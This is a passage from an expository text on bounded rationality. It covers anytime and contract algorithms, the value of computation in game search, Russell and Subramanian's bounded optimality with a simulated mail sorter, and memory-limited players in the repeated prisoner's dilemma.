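where ℓ(x, u) is the cost of the step just taken from state x with setting u. The computer can spend the rest of the minute looking for a cheaper plan, but it must never adopt a more expensive one. Every step away from the target has a positive cost, so the predicted cost keeps falling. It can't fall below zero, and the system therefore settles at the target. (Near the target, the proof also requires each plan to cost no more than a set amount that shrinks to zero at the target itself.)

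A drone is 6 metres too high and can descend at most 3 metres per step. The cost of each step is the square of the drone's distance from the target height at the start of the step, plus the square of the distance it moves. The best four-step plan costs about 60, while a poor plan to descend 1, 1, 1 and 3 metres costs 98. The first step of the poor plan costs 37. The computer can then keep the other three steps and add a step of 0, which gives a plan of 1, 1, 3 and 0 at a cost of 61. Even if the computer never improves the plan, the drone reaches the right height in four steps, at a total cost of 98.

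The theorem therefore guarantees that the drone arrives but not that it takes a good route. The computer must also find a feasible plan first, and a strong gust could make the next one infeasible. Pannocchia and colleagues showed that small disturbances and measurement errors do not prevent the system from staying close to its target, and that optimal control is no more robust to them. They add that any practical controller with limits on the system's state needs a way to recover when its plan becomes infeasible. As long as it has a feasible plan, the optimiser can stop at any moment, like the interruptible algorithms that computer scientists began to study in the 1980s.

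### What the designer gains and loses

Fixed limits let the designer prove what testing could never establish. Three tasks can interrupt one another in a huge number of ways, but the scheduling test needs only each task's run time and period. Limits can also isolate faults. If each program on an aircraft's computer has its own memory and share of processor time, a fault in the cabin display need not affect the flight controls.

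Systems with these benefits are slower on average. A task that usually takes 1 millisecond but has a guaranteed limit of 4 needs 4 milliseconds in the schedule. Even more reserved time goes unused when tasks start at irregular times, as some did in more than 60 per cent of the survey's systems. Liu and Layland suggested treating such a task as if it always came at the shortest possible interval and took the longest possible time. Engineers can make run times more predictable by turning off the cache or all but one of a chip's processor cores. These were among the least common measures in the survey, presumably because they slow everything down.

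Most systems in the survey had several cores, and programs on different cores can delay each other when they use the same memory. The aviation guidance AMC 20-193 requires developers to identify and deal with this interference. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) shows that researchers are still working out how to do this for fast chips. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a tool that checks programs for errors, reports that current timing analysers work separately from the tools that check whether a program gives the right answers. No existing tool verifies both together.

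The program also becomes less general, because someone has to choose the largest input it will accept, often years before anyone knows what it will need. On 18 November 2025 such a limit disrupted a large part of the internet. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, used a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor was a bot. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that Cloudflare's software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 input features to the model. This was faster and prevented unlimited memory use, and 200 seemed ample because the model used only about 60.

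That morning, a change to database permissions filled the list of features with duplicates, taking it past 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's software did not handle this error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. A new list went out every five minutes, and at first only some lists were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

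A higher limit would have prevented this crash, but a long enough list would still have caused one. The underlying fault was that the program had no safe response when it reached the limit. It could have kept using the previous list, which is essentially how the engineers ended the outage. Holzmann's rules call for this kind of recovery action. The limit also didn't stop the fault from disrupting page delivery, even though a website can deliver a page without knowing whether the visitor is a bot. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and add more switches for turning off individual features across its network.

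## Algorithms that trade time for quality, from 1987

The scheduling tests of the 1970s need every task's deadline and longest running time before the system starts. A program that advises doctors in an intensive-care unit may have neither. The patient may stay stable for an hour or stop breathing properly within a minute, and the program may need probabilities from a belief network that is too large to solve exactly. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, set out in 1987 what such a program should do when nobody knows how much time it will have.

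Horvitz complained that computer scientists measured how long a program took to finish, as if an unfinished answer were worthless. He wanted the value of an answer to rise smoothly with the time spent on it, at least over some range, so that losing a little time would reduce its quality only a little. If a program could improve its answer only in jumps, the jumps should be small. The system should pick whichever of its methods has the highest expected value in the circumstances, after allowing for the harm done by delay. Given enough time for a complete analysis, it should reach the best answer.

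In Horvitz's example, a system must decide whether to give a patient an expensive treatment. The decision depends on the probability of a certain condition, which the system can estimate by running random simulations of the whole belief network or by analysing a smaller network without the less important links. The smaller network gives a better estimate at first, but simulation gives a better one later. Simulation is the better choice while the patient can wait, but if the patient's oxygen level starts to fall, the system should switch to the smaller network. Horvitz drew the curves comparing the two methods to illustrate the idea and did not measure them.

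Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when such a system should stop. Suppose that a perfect answer is worth 1, that t seconds of computing produce an answer worth 1 − e^(−kt), and that each second of delay costs c. The net value is

$$1-e^{-kt}-ct,\qquad\text{which is greatest at}\qquad t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}$$

At that moment, the gain from computing slightly longer equals the loss from the delay. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the system should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the loss from delay doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value is only 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act at once. Horvitz and Breese also counted the time spent working out when to stop, but with a ready-made formula this took only a hundredth of a second, so the regress of deciding how long to decide hardly mattered.

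### Performance profiles

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that gives an answer whenever it is stopped, can resume with almost no overhead, and improves its answers predictably the longer it runs. Such methods are also called interruptible. A performance profile shows how good the answer is after each amount of time, and an idealised example is the curve 1 − e^(−kt). Designers find a real profile by running the program on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answers over time.

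Iterative deepening, a common method in game programs, shows what a profile can look like. Shannon's chess program would have searched three moves ahead for each side, or six half-moves. Iterative deepening searches one half-move ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, keeping the best move from the last search it finished. With 30 legal moves in each position and a million positions a second, the search of four half-moves finishes after 0.84 seconds, the search of five after 25 seconds and the search of six after 12.6 minutes. Starting again wastes little, because the first five searches together add only 3.4 per cent to the work of the sixth.

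The profile is therefore a staircase on which each step is about 30 times as long as the one before. Anyone who stops the program between 25 seconds and 12.6 minutes gets the move from the search five half-moves deep, although practical programs also use what the unfinished search has found so far. The improvement at each step has to be measured, for example by having the program play against itself with different time limits. The profile is also only an average. A deeper search sometimes replaces a good move with a worse one, and the running time doesn't show when this has happened.

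Random simulation has a smoother profile. The 18,445 simulated mornings estimate how often a van is late to within one percentage point. A quarter as many would estimate it to within two points, and four times as many to within half a point. The error keeps shrinking, but each halving requires four times as many simulated mornings.

Dean and Boddy used profiles to divide time among several problems, a method they called deliberation scheduling. If every profile flattens steadily, a program can give each second to the problem whose answer would improve most. This rule fails when a program produces nothing useful until it has run for a while. Such a delay made the newspaper's routing problem NP-hard.

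### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Some methods, called contract algorithms, must be given their time budget before they start. The table method for packing a knapsack is an example, because the program must set an acceptable loss before it can round the values. With one second for 100 items, it can set a loss of 0.1 per cent and finish just in time. If someone stops it after half a second, the table is incomplete and the guarantee on the loss no longer holds. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) notes that contract algorithms typically use simpler data structures than interruptible ones, and are often easier to write and maintain.

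In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible. Their method runs the algorithm with a budget of 1 second, restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the longest completed run. The runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Just before 31 seconds, the longest completed run lasted 8 seconds, slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

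The same is true at every later stage. When the run with budget 2^(k+1) is about to finish, almost 2^(k+2) − 1 seconds have passed, and the longest completed run had 2^k. Dividing the elapsed time by that budget gives

$$\frac{2^{k+2}-1}{2^k}=4-\frac{1}{2^k}<4$$

On a machine four times as fast, the longest completed run therefore does at least as much work as a single run on the original machine timed to end at the interruption. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) calls the speed-up needed in the worst case the schedule's acceleration ratio. Without a faster machine, the answer may be only as good as a single run would give in a quarter of the time. For the knapsack, this means a loss of up to 0.4 per cent instead of 0.1. The guarantee starts only when the first run finishes, because there is no answer before then.

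Doubling is the best way to increase the budgets. If each budget is b times the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for either b = 1.5 or b = 3. Small increases waste time on runs that are barely longer than the last, while large ones leave a long wait before the next result. In iterative deepening, the program cannot search a fraction of a half-move, so b is about 30 and the ratio is about 31.

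Less regular schedules do no better. Zilberstein and colleagues (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that four is the lowest possible factor. One way to see this is to let Gᵢ be the time that has passed when run i finishes. Each run should be longer than the one before, since otherwise it adds nothing. For a schedule to achieve a factor of r, the time when run i + 1 finishes can be at most r times the length of run i:

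$$G_{i+1}\le r\,(G_i-G_{i-1})$$

Let ρᵢ be the growth in elapsed time, Gᵢ₊₁/Gᵢ. Dividing by Gᵢ gives

$$\rho_i\le r\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{i-1}}\right)\le\frac{r}{4}\,\rho_{i-1}$$

The second step holds because 1 − 1/ρ is never more than ρ/4, which is equivalent to (ρ − 2)² ≥ 0. If r were less than 4, ρ would shrink by a constant factor with every run and eventually fall below 1, which is impossible because time would have to run backwards. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a factor of four.

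The result applies to one problem on one processor when the time of interruption is unknown. With two processors, the best factor falls to about 2.6. It rises to 6.75 when one processor must keep answers ready for two problems and someone may ask for either.

A forecast of when the interruption will come also helps. If the dispatcher will probably have to stop after ten minutes, a doubling schedule can be timed so that a five-minute run ends at that point, because the schedule can start from any budget. But if the interruption comes a few seconds early, the longest completed run is only 2.5 minutes. It is safer to have a run of 4.5 minutes end after nine. That run is half a minute shorter, but it still finishes if the interruption comes up to a minute early. With either schedule, the factor never exceeds four, however wrong the forecast is. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic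 Settings* (2025) extends this approach to forecasts that improve while the schedule is running.

If the dispatcher is certain of having ten minutes, a single ten-minute run is better than any of these schedules. A slowdown of up to a factor of four is worth accepting only when the dispatcher doesn't know when the interruption will come. Russell later used the same doubling method to build programs that work under any deadline.

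### The value of one more calculation

A performance profile describes a program as a single process that someone can stop or continue. Russell and Eric Wefald wanted a program to choose each step of its own search. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treated a step of computation as an action like any other, with a benefit to weigh against the time it takes. The benefit comes entirely from the chance that the step will lead to a better choice.

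Let Û(a) be the present estimate of how good option a is, Û_S(a) the estimate after computation S, and C(S) the cost of the time that S takes. The value of computation is

$$V(S)=E\Bigl[\max_a \hat U_S(a)\Bigr]-\max_a \hat U(a)-C(S)$$

where E is the average over the possible results of S. The formula assumes that the present estimates are right on average, so that a calculation is as likely to bring good news as bad, allowing for size.

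Suppose a dispatcher expects the coast road to save $50 compared with the usual route, and the hill road to save $44. Working out the hill road in detail would change its estimate to $54 or $34, with equal probability. If the estimate rises to $54, the dispatcher switches to the hill road and gains $4. If it falls to $34, the dispatcher still takes the coast road and gains nothing. The average gain is $2, so the calculation is worth doing if it takes less than $2 of the dispatcher's time.

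Checking the favourite can be just as useful. A calculation that would change the coast road's estimate to $60 or $40 is also worth $2, because at $40 the dispatcher would switch to the hill road and gain $4. But a calculation that could move the hill road's estimate by only $5 is worth nothing, since the dispatcher would take the coast road whatever the result.

When a computation affects only one option, and that option is not the current favourite, the average gain is

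$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

where α is the value of the favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the other option's new estimate. The house seller who paid for each offer used the same formula, with α as the offer in hand.

Ideally, a program would repeatedly perform the computation with the highest value until no computation was worth the time it would take, and then act. But part of a computation's value comes from what the program might compute afterwards, so an exact calculation would have to consider every possible continuation. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, describes how Russell and Wefald avoided this. They valued single steps instead of whole sequences, and they valued each step as if the program would act immediately after it. They called the second simplification the single-step assumption.

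### Calculations that help only together

The single-step assumption can make a program stop too early. Suppose the hill road has two legs, and the dispatcher can work out each one separately for 20 cents. Each calculation raises or lowers the road's estimate by $5, with equal probability. Neither alone could raise it from $44 to more than $49, so neither could change the choice. Under the single-step assumption, each is a waste of 20 cents, and the dispatcher takes the coast road.

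The dispatcher would do better to work out the first leg. If the estimate falls to $39, the dispatcher should stop. If it rises to $49, working out the second leg has an even chance of raising it to $54, which is $4 better than the coast road. That chance is worth $2 on average, or $1.80 after the cost of the calculation. The first calculation also costs 20 cents and has an even chance of leading to this $1.80 gain, so its true value is 70 cents.

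If the probabilities are right, the error is always in this direction. The dispatcher is free to act after one calculation, so the chance to do more can only add to that calculation's value. A program that uses the single-step assumption may choose the wrong calculation, but it never keeps calculating when acting would be best.

Cases like the hill road are common in games. A chess move is only as good as the opponent's best reply allows. If Black has two equally strong replies to a move, discovering that one is weaker than it looked does not make White's move any better, because Black can still play the other. Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search* that Russell and Wefald's game program, MGSS*, therefore had to stop searching once no single position could change its choice. Russell and Wefald themselves called the assumption "untenable in general".

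### Results in Othello

MGSS* still soundly beat an Othello program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions in the same way. Alpha-beta search finds the same move as a full search to the same depth, but skips positions that cannot affect the result. For instance, once one reply shows that a move is worse than another already examined, the search ignores the remaining replies to that move.

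MGSS* generated all the replies to a move at once, so it missed some of these savings. In 1990 Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, described a version called MGSS2 that decides after each reply whether to examine another, and can stop even when the remaining replies might matter a little. Suppose a move has ten replies, whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest of the first six is 0.1. Examining the last four would lower the expected minimum only to about 0.08, so the program may do better to spend its time elsewhere.

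Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches two and six half-moves deep. For each opponent, he adjusted the penalty for using time until MGSS2 played at least as well.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 half-moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 half-moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

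MGSS2 examined about one-sixtieth as many positions as the deeper search it played against, a saving far too large to be luck. Its 6–2 score is weak evidence that it was the stronger player, because an equally strong player would do at least that well in about one match in seven, and Russell had tuned the program to each opponent.

The table gives the number of positions each program examined but omits how long either took, and calculating the value of each step takes time too. Frank makes the same point about MGSS*, whose running time grew faster than the number of positions it examined. Alpha-beta search does so little work at each position that it can examine many useless ones without losing much time. Alpha-beta and its variants have continued to dominate Othello programs, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

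### Later ways of choosing computations

Eric Baum and Warren Smith dropped the single-step assumption, so their program could keep searching when several positions together might change its choice. Their method also allowed for mistakes by both players in later moves, whereas MGSS* treated the scores at the end of its search as accurate. Frank considered their work the best of its kind at the time.

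A more general approach treats the whole process of deciding as a series of choices. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, uses Markov decision processes, which model decisions that each have a cost or reward and lead to a new situation with a certain probability. Here the situation b is everything the program currently believes about its options. Its value W(b) is the best average result from that point on:

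$$W(b)=\max\Bigl\{\max_a \hat U_b(a),\ \max_S\bigl(E[W(b_S)]-C(S)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The first term is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of doing the best computation S and then continuing from the new beliefs b_S. For the hill road with two legs, acting at once is worth $50, while W is $50.70, so the dispatcher should start calculating. The recursion works like the one for a seller with five offers left. Most real problems have far too many possible beliefs to solve the recursion exactly.

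In 2012, Hay, Russell and colleagues proposed a compromise that considers any number of computations about one option but ignores those about the others. This finds the extra 70 cents in the hill road example. It can still miss cases in which the program must revise its estimates of two options before switching to a third.

Choosing computations well became more important with Monte Carlo tree search, which many Go programs adopted from 2006. These programs judge a move by simulating many games that begin with it. The usual rule for choosing the next move to simulate came from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler wants to win on every pull, so trying a bad machine costs money. A program loses only time by simulating a bad move, because only the move it finally plays counts. It can therefore test doubtful moves more often than the gambler would test doubtful machines.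 David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony proposed rules based on this difference in 2012.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) identifies another way a game tree differs from a row of slot machines. A simulation improves the program's present estimates, but it also opens up new positions to examine. Part of its value lies in those later computations, and the single-step assumption leaves that part out.

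The same questions arise when software chooses a machine-learning method for a set of data. Testing each candidate means training a model, which is slow, so these tools usually have a time limit. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe several that already control how they use their time. One starts with methods that worked well on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and spend the remaining time retesting the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that any of these tools divides its time in a provably optimal way, partly because their designers were not trying to solve that problem. According to *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), researchers have also used the value of computation to decide when a language model should reason longer about a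 question.

None of these rules makes the best possible use of a computer's time, and a better rule may take so long to apply that the program does worse. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian saw "no reason to suppose" that the approximations then in use were optimal in any sense. They proposed looking for the best program a given machine could run, whether or not that program reasoned about its own computations.

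## Choosing the best program for a limited machine, 1985–1995

The designer of a chess computer controls its moves, and the positions it examines before each move, only by choosing the program that produces them. Russell and Subramanian argued that designers should optimise the program rather than the individual moves or calculations.

### Four notions of rationality

They called their standard bounded optimality and compared it with three older standards. The differences show in tournament chess, where a player who runs out of time loses.

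Perfect rationality means taking, at every moment, the action with the highest expected utility given what one has seen so far. A perfectly rational player would need no time to think, so no real player is perfectly rational except in trivial games.

A program has calculative rationality if it eventually finds the choice that was right when it began computing. Shannon's exhaustive search of chess has this property, but Russell and Subramanian estimated that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move, so it would lose every game on time. They thought that artificial intelligence researchers had mostly pursued calculative rationality, designing systems that could find the right answer in principle and then trying to speed them up. They suspected that this was a poor place to start.

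Metalevel rationality, one reading of Good's type II rationality, means performing the best possible series of calculations for each decision and then acting. A player with three minutes for a move would examine whichever positions led to the best move in that time. But someone has to work out which positions those are, which is often harder than choosing the move.

Bounded optimality means running the best program that the machine can run. To define it, let an agent function f give an action for every possible history of observations, where "no move yet" counts as an action. Let V(f, **E**) be the expected utility of behaving in this way in a set of environments **E**, each with its own probability. For the chess computer, **E** might be games against a certain population of grandmasters. A perfectly rational agent has the function

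$$f_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

where argmax means "the f that gives the highest value of". Nothing in this definition mentions a machine. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running program l on it, then the machine can produce only the functions in

$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f : f=\text{Agent}(l,M)\ \text{for some}\ l\in L_M\}$$

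This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a feasible function must give each answer on time, while a computable one has only to give it eventually. The perfect function f_opt usually lies outside it. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed looking for

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where V(l, M, **E**) is the value of the behaviour that l produces on M.

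A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million. It can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists, whereas no machine can be perfectly rational. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gave this as the main attraction of the definition.

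The best program need not make the best choice every time. Hüllermeier and colleagues compare this with fitting a simple formula to data, where the best straight line may miss every point and still have the smallest average error of any line. The best program may also be hard to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had considered how a philosophy department admits PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. Russell and Subramanian expected the same of programs.

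### Three procedures and a deadline

They could not identify the best chess program, so they turned to a much simpler kind of machine. It has a set of procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward for following its advice. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine follows the best advice it has so far.

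In one example, a machine has three procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds away, the machine should run only the 5-second procedure. Whenever the deadline is known, or there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, some single procedure is at least as good as any sequence of several.

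Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and that a signal announces it when it comes. If the machine runs all three procedures in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. There is a 50 per cent chance that the signal comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the machine has advice of quality 0.2, and a 30 per cent chance that it comes later, when the quality is 0.5. The program is worth

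$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$$

The 7-second procedure never finishes, so leaving it out makes no difference. Running the 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, since it has an even chance of finishing.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | No deadline, 0.05 per second | Deadline at a random moment within 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-second procedure | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
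| 7-second procedure | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

The machine and its procedures are the same in every column, but the best program changes with the deadline.

A list of procedures does no better than a single one here because of the numbers in the example. Suppose the machine runs procedure a before procedure b, with qualities q_a and q_b and running times t_a and t_b, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to time L. If both can finish by then, running a first changes the value of the program by

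$$\frac{q_a t_b-q_b t_a}{L}$$

Running a before b, instead of b alone, gains the machine q_a if the deadline comes while b is running, but b finishes later and is therefore more likely to be cut off. Adding a raises the expected quality exactly when a has the higher quality per second. All three procedures in the example have a quality of 0.1 per second, so the gain and the loss cancel. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.4, running it before the 5-second one would give an expected quality of 0.35, while no single procedure would give more than 0.32.

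With many procedures, the designer can't try every list. Russell and Subramanian proved that some best list always runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. That still leaves 2ⁿ lists for n procedures, or more than a trillion for 40. They therefore used a table, much as Held–Karp does for routes. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure i at time t, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by then. Numbering the procedures from worst to best,

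$$S(i,t)=\max_{k<i}\bigl[S(k,t-t_i)+(q_i-q_k)(1-P(t))\bigr]$$

where k = 0 stands for having run nothing yet. Procedure i raises the quality from q_k to q_i, but the improvement counts only if the deadline comes after time t. Filling the table takes about n² steps for each unit of total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps, or roughly a millisecond at a billion steps a second.

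### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried this method on a simulated letter-sorting machine. The machine scans the postcode on each letter, then either sends the letter to a bin or rejects it. A letter is worth 1 in the right bin and nothing in the wrong one. The machine must finish with each letter before the next one arrives, at a time that isn't known in advance.

The real machine that gave them the idea used a single neural network. They gave the simulated one 40, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That is 59 per cent for one second, 93 per cent for three and 99 per cent for five. They compared four policies over a range of arrival rates. Under every policy, the machine rejected the letter if no network had finished in time.

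| Policy | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The optimised sequence of networks | About 7 per cent better than the best single network at six letters a minute |
| The best single network | Also does best at about six letters a minute |
| The network whose running time equals the average gap between letters | As good as the best single network for gaps of up to 2 seconds, far worse above 5 |
| The network that finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters | Poor for gaps of up to 3 seconds, about as good as the best single network above 4 |

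The accuracy curve explains much of this. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, a 10-second network was about one percentage point more accurate than a 5-second network, and the next letter often arrived before it finished. The curve also favoured sequences, because the fastest networks had the highest accuracy per second. When letters came quickly, the best sequence was a few short networks. When they came slowly, the best sequence did better because it rejected fewer letters, since its short first network nearly always had some answer ready.

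In another test, the gaps varied more but still averaged 20 seconds. This hardly affected the optimised sequence, and its lead over the best single network grew. A designer who picks one network has to choose it for a typical gap, while a sequence can give a rough answer when the gap is short and a better one when it is long.

A seven per cent gain is worthwhile when it requires no extra hardware. But the score combined accuracy, rejections and speed in proportions the researchers chose, and they assumed the accuracy curve instead of measuring it. If accuracy rose in proportion to running time, as quality does in the three-procedure example, a sequence would bring a much smaller gain.

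### Is the best program harder to find than the answer?

The mail sorter's designer fills the table only once, before the machine starts work, and the machine uses the result for every letter it sorts. The large number of possible programs is therefore not a problem here, although it makes choosing a whole program look even harder than planning the thinking for one decision.

The table requires the designer to know the quality of each procedure and how the gaps between letters vary. This resembles the information that Simon said a house seller would lack. Russell and Subramanian answered part of the objection by showing that a system can learn good procedures and their qualities from experience. Suppose that each learned procedure is within ε of the best possible one with its running time, and that the estimate of its quality is within ε_q of the truth. Then the program l built from these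 procedures satisfies

$$V(l_{\text{opt}},M,\mathbf{E})-V(l,M,\mathbf{E})\le\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$$

The estimation error counts twice because the chosen program may look better than it is by ε_q, while a better one looks worse than it is by the same amount.

About 26,500 letters are enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. At six letters a minute, that takes about three days. If each of three networks is within two points of the best for its running time, with the same confidence, the resulting program has at least a 94 per cent chance of being within 0.04 of the best possible one. The guarantee applies only to kinds of procedure that a system can learn in this way, and the researchers postponed work on learning the running times and the pattern of arrivals.

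Finding the best chess program is harder. Estimating one program's expected score against grandmasters with the same precision could take 26,500 games, or about 15 years at five hours a game. There are also 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, and nobody has a table that reduces them to a manageable number. Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer, and they conceded that strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve for larger sets of programs.

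The objection therefore succeeds against bounded optimality as a general method of design. In practice, designers search for a good program until their own time runs out, and the tools that Hüllermeier and colleagues studied search for machine-learning methods in the same way. The definition of l_opt still describes the designers' goal, which is a program that does well on average on the machine they have. A proof that a program would find the best move if it had 10⁵⁰ times the available time doesn't help them.

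Russell and Subramanian also left open a problem about learning. In their theorem, learning happens before the program starts work, but an agent that keeps learning while it works may have no single best program. If its memory is too small to hold everything it will need, it has to plan over a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete.

### A program that suits more than one machine

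The best program for an 8-megabyte computer may be a poor one for a 16-megabyte computer, and in the simple example the best program changed whenever the deadline did. A theory that required a new analysis for every machine would be of little use. Complexity theory had avoided this problem by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian did the same.

They called a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if it would be at least as good as any other on a machine that was faster by some fixed factor. More exactly, let V*(l, M, n) be the value of program l on machine M in the worst environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast. The program l qualifies if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n above n₀,

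$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ge V^*(l',M,n)$$

For example, suppose the task is to sort a list and the value of the result falls as time passes. A program that takes twice as many steps as the best one qualifies with k = 2. A program that takes n² steps when the best takes n log₂ n does not qualify, because the extra speed it needs to match the best grows with the list, from 100 times for 1,000 items to 50,000 times for a million. Russell and Subramanian proved that the usual definition of an optimal algorithm is a special case of theirs, in which a wrong answer is worth nothing and a right answer is worth less the longer it takes. Their definition also covers programs that give rough answers early. A similar definition gives the machine k times as much memory instead of k times the speed.

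A universal program must qualify under any kind of time pressure. It uses the doubling method that makes a contract algorithm interruptible, running the best program for each deadline in turn. With the three procedures above and deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the 2-second procedure for the second and again for the third, and runs the 7-second procedure for the fourth.

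On a machine four times as fast, these runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, the universal program is worth 0.55, more than twice the best program's 0.25 on the original machine. The faster machine accounts for this advantage, since a program designed for that distribution of deadlines would be worth 0.58 on it. On the original machine, the universal program's 7-second run would end after 11 seconds, too late to be of use, and the program would be worth only 0.16. A designer who doesn't know the distribution therefore loses about 4 per cent of the achievable value on the fast machine and about 36 per cent on the slow one.

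The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops then. If delay merely reduces the value of the result, the doubling schedule doesn't show when further work is no longer worthwhile, so the designer must supply an aspiration level calculated in advance. Simon's satisficing thus reappears as part of an optimal design.

In the mail sorter, the universal program on the faster machine sorted more letters and made fewer errors than the program designed for each arrival pattern did on the ordinary machine. Such programs can also serve as components of larger systems, because a designer can build each one without knowing how much time it will get. Dividing a known amount of time among the components is easy if they form a simple tree.

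The asymptotic definition answers the objection about machines as complexity theory does, and it has the same weakness. A program could qualify even if the factor k were a billion, or if it did well only in environments too complex to arise. Similarly, the 2026 procedure for 3-SAT is no faster than exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store. Russell and Subramanian said that they would be happy with a qualifying program "unless k were enormous". They speculated that good designs would remain good across a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine was not so small that every extra byte mattered or so powerful that it could compute perfect decisions.

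### Players who cannot count the rounds

Game theorists had already moved from choosing actions to choosing programs, though they limited memory. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point than cooperating.

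When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for defecting, so cooperation can pay. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) explains why cooperation breaks down if both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, neither player fears future punishment, so both defect. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99. The same argument applies to round 98 and every earlier round. Each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they could have had.

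A limit on memory can block this argument. A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states and one action for each, and its next state depends only on its current state and the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states.

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat for n rounds. Each gets 3n points. The only way to do better against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for n − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which gives 3n + 1. Any earlier defection loses more through retaliation than it gains. But an automaton that defects only in the last round must be in a different state in every round, so it needs n states. If it were in the same state in rounds 5 and 8, say, it would repeat the same three actions forever, because its opponent always cooperates, and never defect. If each player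 can have at least two states but fewer than n, neither can gain by changing automaton, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

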